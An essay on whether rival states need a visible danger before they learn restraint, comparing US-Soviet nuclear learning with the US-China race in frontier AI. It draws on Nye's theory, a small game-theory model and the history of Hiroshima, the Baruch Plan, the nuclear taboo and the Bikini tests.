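# Does learning between rivals need a visible danger? Nuclear weapons and AI compared

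## The claim that rivals must see a danger before they learn from it

In the study of the Cold War, nuclear learning is the process by which governments came to see their own interests differently as they found out more about nuclear weapons. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and aimed them at each other. In the same decades, though they remained enemies, they stopped testing the weapons in the atmosphere, set up a direct line between their capitals, worked to keep other countries from getting the bomb and eventually limited their own arsenals.

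Artificial intelligence has revived the question of how Washington and Moscow managed their nuclear rivalry. The United States and China lead the world in building frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, and each treats the other as its main competitor. Researchers and officials worry that people might use such systems to attack computer networks or help make biological weapons. They also worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. If Washington and Moscow learned restraint from the danger of the bomb, Washington and Beijing might learn it from the danger of AI. A common reply is that they cannot, because the bomb's danger was plain to everybody, while AI's is hard to see, disputed and likely to hurt some countries more than others. This reply assumes that rivals learn from a danger only once they have seen it.

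### What Nye meant by learning

The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) gave the idea of nuclear learning its best-known form in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*. Nye argued that no single set of rules governed the whole security relationship, but that the two governments had built security regimes on narrower issues, meaning rules and habits that restrained them both. He thought scholars at the time left something out by explaining superpower relations almost entirely through realism, the theory that states seek security and respond to one another's strength. He found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces.

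Nye returned to the subject a generation later in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), asking what the nuclear record might teach governments about cyber security. He wrote that learning between countries happens when new knowledge gradually changes how governments see their national interests and so leads to new policies. In his account, shared conclusions came first, and contact and cooperation came later. Each government worked out on its own that the weapons were too destructive to use, that false alarms and accidents could start a war, that exports of "peaceful" nuclear technology would not stay peaceful, and that the arms race was costly and unstable. Nye called this concurrence of beliefs. On the arms race, it took more than two decades to lead to formal cooperation. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never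 be fought" until 1985, when both governments had long behaved as if they believed it.

Nye also held that learning is "lumpy". Large organisations often learn through crises, because one dramatic event helps people organise and discuss many scattered experiences. But he added that rivals can also learn without crises. Two sides that expect to deal with each other for a long time can discover by trial that cooperation benefits them, and small agreements can make later ones easier. Informal meetings can also help, such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs talked. Cooperation developed at different speeds, beginning in the mid-1960s on the spread of weapons and reaching the arms race itself only in the 1970s.

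### New means and new aims

Nye distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds a better means to the same aim, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders the aim. He took the distinction from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied organisations and called the two kinds "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning.

His notes contain an example of simple learning. The US Air Force had doubts about putting missiles on trains, but after watching the Soviets keep their SS-24 missile trains in garrison, it decided that doing the same might be safe enough. One rival learned from the other and found a better way to compete. Accepting that nobody could win a nuclear war was complex learning because it changed what the forces were for. The same distinction would apply to AI. A government alarmed by the theft of an AI model might tighten its computer security and keep racing, in which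 case it would have learned something, but nothing that helps its rival.

Analysts disagree about whether to count only the deep kind of learning. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf thinks no single definition is best for every purpose and that the choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. But for anyone who wants to lower the chance of nuclear war, he singles out learning that countries share.

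"Moscow learned" and "Washington learned" are shorthand for arguments inside each government that some people won and others kept contesting. Nye recounts that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a civilian investigator that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. When the investigator protested that this was not national policy, LeMay answered, "It's my policy." Soviet officers at the arms talks complained that the Americans discussed military secrets in front of the Soviet delegation's own civilians. In 1965 a Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve politics, while a lieutenant colonel warned that ruling out victory in advance would disarm the army morally.

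### Five questions about how plain a danger is

People who say that the nuclear danger was plain usually run several things together. The legibility of a danger is how far those who must respond to it can see it, measure it, trace it to its cause and recognise that they share it. It breaks down into five questions:

1. Can people see the harm, or at least its effects?
2. Can they measure how large or how likely it is?
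3. Can they trace it to a cause?
4. Does it threaten both rivals?
5. Is it common knowledge, so that each rival knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on?

A danger can be visible in one sense but not in another. Radioactive material is invisible, yet inspectors can detect tiny traces of it. A failure in a banking system can be obvious while its cause stays in doubt for months. Two governments may each privately fear the same thing without knowing that the other does.

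Whether rivals can see a danger also depends on who has the information about it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, run most of the technical tests, and have commercial reasons to keep the results to themselves. A danger may therefore be fairly clear to a few hundred engineers but hardly visible to the ministers who would have to negotiate about it. Secrecy had a similar effect in the early nuclear age, so this alone does not distinguish AI from nuclear weapons.

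### The argument in premises

Laid out in order, the case against learning from AI danger runs like this:

1. The destructiveness of nuclear weapons was plain to both the United States and the Soviet Union.
2. Because it was plain, both feared the same thing.
3. Their common fear led them to the same lessons, and the lessons led to restraint.
4. The dangers of AI are not plain in this way.
5. Therefore the United States and China cannot learn restraint from AI as the earlier rivals learned it from the bomb.

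Nobody seems to have argued all five steps in this form, but several writers have supplied the parts. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) of Chatham House wrote that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable" risk to human existence from early on, that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons do, and that deep fear of nuclear war was a main motive for the treaties that followed. In June 2023, they saw no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic danger from AI. They were arguing against a proposed AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and did not discuss learning between rivals. Their strongest contrast is that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which leave measurable signatures, while software needs neither. This matters more for whether anyone could check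 an agreement than for whether fear could produce one. Their claim that the risk was quantifiable from early on also fits poorly with their best number, that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human life, because they credit it to recent calculations.

By 2026 the comparison had reached ministers. In *Britain's place in the new world order*, an essay Chatham House published that July, Yvette Cooper (2026), then British foreign secretary, listed technological change among the pressures making the world more dangerous. Stan (2026), in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*, reported the passage that drew attention, which said that agreement on nuclear weapons came only after the world had seen Hiroshima and that governments must not wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima". *UK foreign secretary warns world cannot wait for AI Hiroshima*, in MIT Sloan Management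 Review Middle East, gives a longer wording, which adds that the world then asked what would happen if the technology "fell into the wrong hands". This is a fear of third parties, which rivals can share without trusting each other, and it differs from fear of one another's arsenals.

Wilkinson and colleagues go further than Cooper in expecting that a crisis will have to come first. They write that international regimes have rarely grown out of foresight alone. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tension had blocked, although experts had long understood the risk. An AI crisis could create a similar opportunity, but it would be brief and would not guarantee an agreement. They therefore propose preparing in advance, for example by having treaty drafts ready. However, the three episodes they study in detail are all crises, so they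 can show how governments use such an opportunity but not how often governments act without one.

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, finds even this too hopeful. He thinks some AI disaster is more than 90 per cent likely, and he doubts that one would be enough. A handful of states controlled the development of nuclear weapons, while AI resembles "ten separate Manhattan projects" run by competing companies. No obvious logic of mutual destruction restrains Washington and Beijing, and the first disaster will not hurt all countries, companies and people equally. The world took a quarter of a century to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force, in 1970, even after Hiroshima and with mutual destruction in prospect.

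These writers agree that a visible catastrophe matters but disagree about how. On a strong reading, rivals cannot learn restraint until a catastrophe, or something close to one, has visibly happened. On a weak reading, a visible catastrophe makes learning quicker or more likely, but other things can have the same effect. Cooper urges governments to act before a disaster, which makes sense only if the strong reading is false. Garton Ash separately questions whether a catastrophe would be *sufficient*.

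The five-step argument has a gap that only the strong reading can fill. Even if plain danger did lead the superpowers to restraint, it does not follow that rivals facing a less plain danger will fail to get there. Similarly, a fire alarm waking one family does not show that a family without an alarm will sleep through the smoke. The conclusion requires the further claim that only a plain danger could have worked. One historical success cannot establish that claim, but cases in which the danger was obscure could establish or refute it.

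The earlier steps are also open to doubt. Nye stresses how little anyone had seen. No nuclear weapon was used in war after Nagasaki, and strategists built elaborate theories from assumptions about rational opponents. When a general pressed his war plans on Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon in the early 1960s, Enthoven replied that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. Awareness of what the weapons could do grew gradually, through tests and modelling. So people knew what a single bomb could do to a city, but they could only guess how a nuclear war would unfold.

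It is also uncertain how much of the restraint came from fear. Nye quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suspected that American caution "may owe more to the moral and public relations-sensibilities of Washington officials" than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis was right, part of the restraint came from shame or concern for reputation, which do not depend on a rival being frightened too.

The first months of the atomic age offer poor support for the idea that common fear leads to common lessons, because people who had heard the same news reached different conclusions. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, an article in the American magazine *The Nation*, recalls that within days of Hiroshima the magazine's editor called for an empowered international body to take charge of the bomb. President Truman suggested that the United States should act as trustee of the new force. The Soviet Union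 rejected the first American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, as a trick to preserve the American monopoly.

The weak reading holds up better. In *Nuclear Learning*, Michael Krepon asked fellow arms control specialists how they had come to the field. Most traced it to a period of public anxiety, such as the years of school air-raid drills, the great crises or the fallout from nuclear tests. These recollections come only from people who stayed in the profession, so they leave out anyone the same fears led to build weapons. Still, they suggest that visible danger can lead to restraint more slowly than the argument assumes, through people who were frightened when young and negotiated treaties decades later.

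*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that comparing AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleading and that nuclear winter is a closer parallel. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and people know of it only through models. If that parallel is right, the nuclear age also had a danger that was hard to see, and we can ask how the rivals understood it.

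### An illustration with invented numbers

A small game shows what fear can and cannot do between rivals. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real government.

Two governments each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or restrain themselves. D is the danger as a government perceives it, meaning the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to that government. If both restrain, there is no risk of disaster and each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 6 − D because it gains a lead but risks the disaster. The other gets −D because it has no lead and the disaster would reach it too. If both race, each gets 3 − D.

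| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | −D |
| Race | 6 − D | 3 − D |

If the rival races (right-hand column), racing beats restraint by 3 however large D is. Stopping alone does not remove the danger, so no amount of fear makes it sensible. If the rival restrains (left-hand column), restraint is better when 4 is more than 6 − D, which means when D exceeds 2.

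Below that point the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they end up worse off than if both had held back. Above it they are in a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a rabbit. In this illustration, a rise in perceived danger past 2 is enough to change the game. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, by the columnist Andreas Kluth, applied both games to the United States and China and wished that the two would start playing the stag hunt.

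The outcome still depends on how likely each government thinks the other is to show restraint. If a government puts that chance at *p*, restraint brings it, on average, 4*p* − D(1 − *p*). Racing brings (6 − D)*p* + (3 − D)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 3 + 3*p* − D. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only when *p* is 3/(D + 1) or higher. At D = 5 the government must think the other side at least 50% likely to show restraint. At D = 8 the threshold falls to one in three, while just above D = 2 the government must be almost certain. Greater fear lowers the trust that restraint requires, but some trust is always needed.

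Now suppose one government holds D = 5 and the other D = 1. Against a restrained rival, the less worried government gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraint. Against a racing rival, it gets 2 by racing and −1 by restraint, so it races in either case. If the worried government understands this, it races too, because racing gets it −2 and restraint −5. Both would have preferred joint restraint, which gives each of them 4. Their values of D may differ because they disagree about how likely the disaster is, or because they agree on that but expect the harm to fall mainly on one of them, which is roughly what Garton Ash fears. If a catastrophe frightened only its victim, both governments would still race.

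Suppose instead that both hold D = 5, but each believes the other holds 1. Each expects the other to race whatever happens, so it races too. Each gets −2 where 4 was available. Each then sees its rival race, as a government with little fear would, so experience appears to confirm the mistake. Further private evidence of danger would not help. Even if it raised D to 50 on both sides, both would still race while the false beliefs lasted. A government can also be wrong about what its rival thinks of it. It may know that its rival is frightened and still race, because it thinks the rival believes it is unafraid and will race for that reason. This is why the fifth question about legibility concerns common knowledge.

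If both governments saw an explosion, and each knew the other had seen it, D would rise and each government would learn something about the other's D. A joint test, a model that scientists in both countries accept, or a frank conversation might do the same. The game doesn't show which of these would convince governments, so that question requires historical evidence.

Nye's remark about rivals who deal with each other repeatedly suggests a route to restraint that hardly depends on fear. If the game is repeated and each side races permanently once the other has raced, a government with D = 1 gains 1 by breaking the truce (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If it values each round at more than a third of the one before, it does better by keeping the truce. It has to see its rival's conduct, but the danger can stay fairly obscure. Kluth accepts that repeated play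 steadied the Cold War but doubts that it will steady the AI race, because everything about AI changes too quickly. He may be right, since a government that expects the next round to decide everything has no reason to value the rounds after it.

### Fear or the balance of forces

A realist would say that most of this is beside the point, because states respond to the distribution of power among them, as Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). On this account, the superpowers grew cautious because each had acquired forces that could destroy the other after absorbing an attack. This mutual assured destruction turned out to be, in Nye's phrase, "a fact, not a policy". The superpowers needed only a count of each other's weapons, perhaps a rough one, and no deep learning. Nye reports the judgement of McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, that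 a few Soviet bombs were enough to deter the United States in the Cuban missile crisis, despite overwhelming American superiority in numbers.

A realist expects behaviour in the game to change when the other numbers change, even if D stays the same. Suppose a lone racer can no longer gain a useful lead, because its rival would catch up at once, and the 6 in the table falls to 4. A government with D = 1 now gets 3 by racing alone and 4 by joint restraint. It will restrain if it thinks the chance that the other will restrain is at least three quarters, even though it is no more frightened than before.

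The realist view of AI is bleak for now. Kluth describes an American president who thinks his country is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, and a Chinese leadership that is slightly behind and sees no way to ease off without losing. Neither side would change its position merely because the danger became easier to see. Garton Ash's remark that AI lacks a logic of mutual destruction is also a realist point, although he makes it in an essay about catastrophe. It concerns what the two sides could do to each other, and it would hold even if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI is.

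Nye wrote in 1987 that both theories had something to contribute, and in 2011 he allowed that governments redefine their interests partly by adjusting to structural changes in their situation and partly through contact with others. That is sensible, but it makes the learning claim harder to test, because almost any episode of restraint will fit one half of the account or the other. Timing can help somewhat to separate the two. Restraint is evidence for learning if it comes as new knowledge spreads while the balance of forces stays the same, and for realism if it follows a shift in the balance with nothing new known about the danger. Episodes are hard to classify when one invention changed both the knowledge and the balance at once, as the hydrogen bomb did within a decade of Hiroshima.

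## Hiroshima and Nagasaki: what the world saw and what it was not shown

The premise that both superpowers plainly saw the nuclear danger rests mainly on the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Klyman and Piliero (2024) express the common view in *AI and the A-bomb*, where they call nuclear governance a response to the annihilation of the two cities. If they are right, both governments should have come to fear the same danger in the years just after 1945 and held back because of it.

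On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It exploded with a force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Three days later another aircraft dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, and on 15 August Japan announced its surrender.

### Ruins, photographs and an uncertain count

The public soon learned what blast and fire had done. President Truman announced the Hiroshima attack within a day, and on 8 August Eleanor Roosevelt wrote in her newspaper column that the next war might destroy whole peoples. Miller, in *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies*, notes that millions of Americans saw the 20 August issue of Life magazine, which carried photographs of both cities. He contrasts this with dangers people know only from speculative scenarios.

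The number of dead was harder to establish, and it still is. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), a Japanese–American institute, has followed the survivors' health for decades. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* estimates that 90,000 to 166,000 people died in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months. The Hiroshima range is about a quarter to nearly half of the city's population. The bombs destroyed military personnel records and killed entire families, leaving nobody to report their deaths, and no one knows how many forced labourers were in the two cities.

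Photographs of the ruins also did not show the harm that took time to appear. Radiation killed many people over the following weeks, some of whom had no visible wound, and caused cancers for decades. Among the survivors whom RERF studies, radiation accounts for nearly half of the deaths from leukaemia and about a tenth of solid cancers.

### The illness that officials played down

Leslie Nakashima, a Japanese-American correspondent looking for his mother, sent United Press a dispatch from Hiroshima on 27 August. Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki* calls it the first widespread report on the scale of the devastation. The Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett arrived on 3 September, after a 21-hour train journey. *Voice and Silence in the First Nuclear War* (Tanter, 2005) reprints the story Burchett typed there for the London Daily Express. He described hospital patients who had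 been unhurt by the explosion but were now losing their hair, bleeding and dying from what he called "the atomic plague".

On 7 September Brigadier-General Thomas Farrell, deputy head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, answered Burchett at a press conference in Tokyo. He said the bomb had exploded too high to leave dangerous radiation behind. He attributed the hospital cases to blast and burns, and told Burchett that he had fallen for Japanese propaganda.

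The two men were arguing about different things, and each was right about one of them. The patients Burchett saw were evidence that the explosion had given thousands of people a lethal dose of radiation. The ground was a much smaller danger by the time he arrived. RERF estimates that a person who had stood at the centre of Hiroshima from just after the explosion until today would have absorbed a dose of at most 0.8 gray. Without treatment, about 4 gray kills roughly half the people exposed to it. Nearly 80 per cent of the 0.8 gray came in the first day, when fires kept most people away. Tanter gives more weight to residual radiation and cites a leukaemia rate three times the national average among people who entered the city within three days, but on his account too the danger had fallen steeply before Burchett arrived. When officials dismissed Burchett's claim that the ground was still dangerous,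 they also dismissed his stronger claim that radiation from the bomb was killing people.

They soon had better information. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, include a report of 27 November 1945 from Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, to its head, General Leslie Groves. Warren wrote that of about 4,000 patients admitted to hospitals in the two cities, 1,300 showed effects of radiation, and about half of those had died. Three days later a Senate committee asked Groves whether any radioactive residue remained. He replied that there was none, "a very positive 'none'". This did not strictly contradict Warren, who had counted people harmed by the explosion. Groves also told the senators that radiation sickness was "a very pleasant way to die".

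The public heard little about radiation partly out of official ignorance. The historian Janet Brodie, in The Conversation's *The little-known history of secrecy and censorship in wake of atomic bombings*, points out that even the Manhattan Project's scientists had only theoretical calculations of what the radiation would do. But she also writes that officials celebrated the blast and deliberately suppressed news of the radiation, partly because they wanted the public to regard the bomb as an ordinary "combat bomb" and not to associate it with chemical warfare. Four American teams investigated the two cities in the months after Japan's surrender, and the government classified all their reports as secret or top secret.

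In Japan the occupation authorities went further. A press code of 19 September 1945 forbade anything that might "disturb the public tranquillity", and censors used it to keep medical data about the bombings out of print. Japanese doctors therefore lost one way to share what they had learned about treatment. In 1946 American officials confiscated a documentary about the bombs' effects, with every print and negative they knew of, but the film crew had hidden a copy. Tanter reports that the newspaper Asahi Shimbun published photographs of survivors' scars only as the occupation was ending. The censors had some reason to suspect propaganda, since American codebreakers had intercepted a message in which the Japanese foreign minister urged his diplomats to exploit the bombings for that purpose. But fear of propaganda does not explain why they withheld treatment reports from doctors.

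Americans got a fuller picture a year after the bombings. John Hersey spent three weeks in May 1946 interviewing survivors, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey’s “Hiroshima”*, and The New Yorker gave its whole issue of 31 August to his 30,000-word account of six of them. The issue sold out on newsstands, and the mayor of Princeton asked every resident to read it, as Literary Hub's *The New Yorker Article Heard Round the World* recounts. Radio networks in the United States and Britain broadcast the whole text. The strong reaction prompted Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, to reply with *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, an article that BBC's *How John Hersey’s Hiroshima revealed the horror of the bomb* (2016) calls a "defiant justification".

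### What Americans concluded

Most Americans approved of the bombings. In August 1945 Gallup asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Eighty-five per cent approved and 10 per cent disapproved. That autumn Elmo Roper's pollsters, working for Fortune magazine, offered people a choice of positions:

| What the United States should have done | Share choosing it |
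|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs at all | 4.5% |
| Dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and a second on a city only if Japan did not surrender | 13.8% |
| Used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

More people wished the United States had dropped extra bombs than wished it had dropped none or held a demonstration first. They gave these answers at the end of a brutal war and before Hersey's article, so the results reflect feeling about Japan at least as much as fear of the bomb. Another Gallup question was more closely related to the danger itself. It asked whether the bomb's development had been a good or a bad thing. In September 1945, 69 per cent said good and 17 per cent bad. By October 1947 the figures were 55 and 38. Hersey's article may have contributed to the change, but so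 may the growing quarrel with Moscow and the scientists who had been campaigning since the end of the war.

Many of those scientists had built the bomb. They formed a federation, lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy and set out to frighten the public into supporting international control. In 1946 they published *One World or None*, a book of essays with the same title as The Nation's August 1945 editorial. Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and the columnist Walter Lippmann contributed. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, described what the same bomb would do to Manhattan. The book became a bestseller, and a short film followed.

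Others used the same fear to argue for more weapons. W. H. Lawrence of The New York Times visited both cities in September 1945 and concluded that Americans must "retain and perfect our air offense", or Indianapolis, Washington or Detroit might be next. Morrison also asked Americans to imagine an atomic bomb on an American city, but he drew the opposite conclusion. An October 1945 editorial in The Nation explained why Lawrence's conclusion was likely to win. On both sides, it said, fear of a possible enemy had more political force than "the more distant fear of atomic destruction".

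### Stalin's answer

Soviet leaders were afraid too, but mainly of the American bomb. Holloway says in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and those around him saw the attack as directed against the Soviet Union. Two days after the attack, Stalin told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that Soviet scientists had been working on the same problem without solving it. The American record of their meeting appears in The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima*.

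On 20 August Stalin's government put the atomic project under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security apparatus. According to a later, second-hand account, Stalin told the project's leaders that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance of power, and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. *Stalin and the bomb* (Holloway, 1994) devotes two chapters to the project's acceleration. Staff from the Soviet embassy in Tokyo visited Hiroshima that September and reported that rumour had distorted accounts of the damage, much as American generals were saying in public. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

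Stalin did not need photographs of the ruins to reach this conclusion. His scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943, and his spies had told him about the American project before it had produced a weapon. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it. This was alarming, but it gave him a reason to catch up. His reported remark about the balance fits the realist account better than it fits Nye's idea of learning. In terms of the earlier game, Hiroshima raised the danger each government perceived, but it also made it more valuable to be ahead and worse to be behind.

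### Two plans for international control

The United States did try to use the shock to reach an agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, published a report by a panel of advisers chaired by David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by Oppenheimer. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because countries would need the same mines and plants for peaceful purposes as for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge their intentions. They proposed that an international authority own or run all the dangerous stages, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and leave countries only the safer work.

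Under this scheme, a government that seized one of the plants would reveal its intention at once, and other countries would have time to respond before it could make a bomb. The authority would also spread the plants among countries so that seizing one would not give any country a decisive lead. The advisers wanted to make cheating easy to detect, so that governments would not have to rely on trust or on fear of another Hiroshima.

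Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position at the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His plan kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order, banning nuclear weapons and destroying all existing bombs within three months, with controls to be worked out separately.

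Each government's plan asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would destroy their only advantage and then hope that a closed country was keeping its word. More fear would not have settled this quarrel, because neither government was confident enough that the other would keep its side of the bargain. The United States did not help the negotiations by going ahead with atomic tests at Bikini Atoll two weeks after Baruch's speech. At the end of December the UN commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

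Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's demand about the veto was a mistake, and it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. Gentler terms would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb ten months earlier, and the inspections in either version of the American plan would have exposed it. The American public was also reluctant to give up the atomic monopoly, and Congress passed a law in August 1946 that barred sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

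On this record, the most visible catastrophe of the nuclear age led first to fear and an arms race. The American and Soviet governments both knew what the bomb could do, and each knew that the other knew. But only the United States had the bomb, which it had used on a third country, so the danger was not yet the same for both. Hiroshima showed how dangerous nuclear war would be, but it also made the bomb more desirable. Anyone who expects a visible disaster to teach rivals restraint has to explain why it would not also make them want the weapon.

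### The nuclear taboo

The images may have slowly discouraged governments from using nuclear weapons, even though they did not stop them from building more. No government has used one in war since Nagasaki. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, argues that this is partly because of a taboo, a shared moral conviction that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. In her account, public revulsion, campaigns by governments without the bomb and the scruples of some leaders built up the taboo over decades. She compares American decisions in four wars: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991. Fear of Soviet retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States held back in the last three, because its opponents had no nuclear weapons.

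Truman showed traces of this feeling very early. On 10 August 1945 he barred further atomic attacks on Japan without his express order. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

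Officials also knew that the public might come to feel the same way. Tanter quotes NSC 30, a National Security Council policy paper of 1948, which warned that public debate about using the bomb might confront Americans with "a moral question of vital significance". He takes this as proof that the government wanted to prevent such a debate. It can equally support Tannenwald, since officials would have had little reason to worry about the question unless they expected many people to disagree with them.

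Tannenwald's critics include T. V. Paul, another political scientist, who prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. Leaders have repeatedly considered nuclear strikes and threatened them, he argues, and people do not usually weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a real taboo. In his view, leaders held back partly because they worried about their country's reputation and the precedent they would set, and partly for moral reasons. Realists add that the bomb had little military value against the dispersed forces the Americans faced in Korea and Vietnam, and that in 1950 Washington wanted to save its small stockpile for a war in Europe. Tannenwald accepts that such calculations mattered, especially in Korea, but says they do not explain why the aversion was so strong later on.

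The public's aversion may also be shallower than she supposes. In a study published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a long ground war with Iran. About 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill two million civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Survey respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers, and presidents making real decisions may feel more constrained. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hiroshima taught the American public that such an attack is unthinkable.

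The timing matters most for the question of learning, because American leaders were still resisting the taboo on atomic weapons years after Hiroshima. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. They evidently felt its force but did not accept it. In March 1955, nearly ten years after Hiroshima and nearly nine after Hersey's article, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use such weapons against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Tannenwald gives much of the credit for hardening the taboo to the protest movement of the later 1950s. Many people in that movement had been frightened by a danger closer to home, the radioactive dust from the superpowers' own tests.

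## Atmospheric tests and the hydrogen bomb, 1946–1955

After Nagasaki, the only nuclear explosions anyone saw were tests. If rivals learn by seeing a danger, the American and Soviet governments should have learned a great deal from the next ten years of tests. The United States conducted the first two in July 1946 at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, and many people who followed them decided the bomb was less terrible than they had thought.

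### Two bombs at Bikini

The US Navy wanted to find out what atomic bombs would do to warships. A joint army and navy task force anchored more than 90 target ships in the lagoon, some captured from Germany and Japan. The Truman administration invited journalists, as well as two observers from each country on the United Nations commission then debating the Baruch Plan. Mitchel (1946), who served on the task force's press staff, reports in *Operation Crossroads* that more than 160 correspondents covered the first test.

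On 1 July a bomber dropped a Nagasaki-type plutonium bomb with a yield of 23 kilotons (23,000 tons of TNT). It missed its target by several thousand feet, sank five ships and damaged about 40 more. Most reporters watched from at least 18 miles away and could see little but the cloud. Some of them, eager to be first, wrote that the bomb was "not so much", a phrase Mitchel attributes to a Russian observer. Many kept to their first version even after they toured the fleet the next day and saw the wrecked superstructures near the centre. Two radio correspondents 240 miles away falsely reported on air that the bomb had exploded a mile and a half too high. In Mitchel's view, the coverage turned the bomb from a terrifying myth into a practical joke, "like an exploding cigar".

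The Otago Daily Times' *Fear of War* (1946) reported the American scientist Dr Compton as saying that colleagues had worried the world would look at the test and say, "It's not so bad after all." William Laurence, The New York Times' atomic specialist, returned from Bikini alarmed at the public's complacency. The Trotskyist writer Glotzer (1946), who quoted him, blamed this complacency on the navy's publicity and on the press.

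These were impressions, and opinion research gives a milder picture. Eberhart (2020) quotes a survey from the first years after the war, which found that many Americans were surprised that the bombs had not sunk more ships but still believed that the bomb was in a class of its own. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the bomb was a bad thing also more than doubled between 1945 and 1947, which fits poorly with a lasting loss of fear. The tests probably brought relief for a time without changing what most people believed about the weapon.

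The second test, on 25 July, was more dangerous but drew about half as many correspondents. The task force exploded the bomb under water, which threw up a column of about a million tons of water and covered the ships in radioactive mist. An evaluation board appointed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the ships had become "radioactive stoves" and would have killed everyone aboard with radiation that nobody could see or feel. All the pigs on the target ships died within a month. Documents from the National Security Archive show that naval officers still kept sending men aboard to clean the ships, because they did not grasp that a spotless deck could be dangerous. Stafford Warren, the doctor who had counted the radiation cases in Japan, did not persuade the admiral in charge to stop until 10 August.

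The board finished its top secret report more than a year later, warning that atomic weapons, together with others such as biological ones, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". The State and Defense departments did not want a detailed public discussion of such things, and the government kept the report secret until 1975. The board's members had the best evidence available, but they did not recommend restraint. They wanted the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons and Congress to let the president wage preventive war on countries that were acquiring them.

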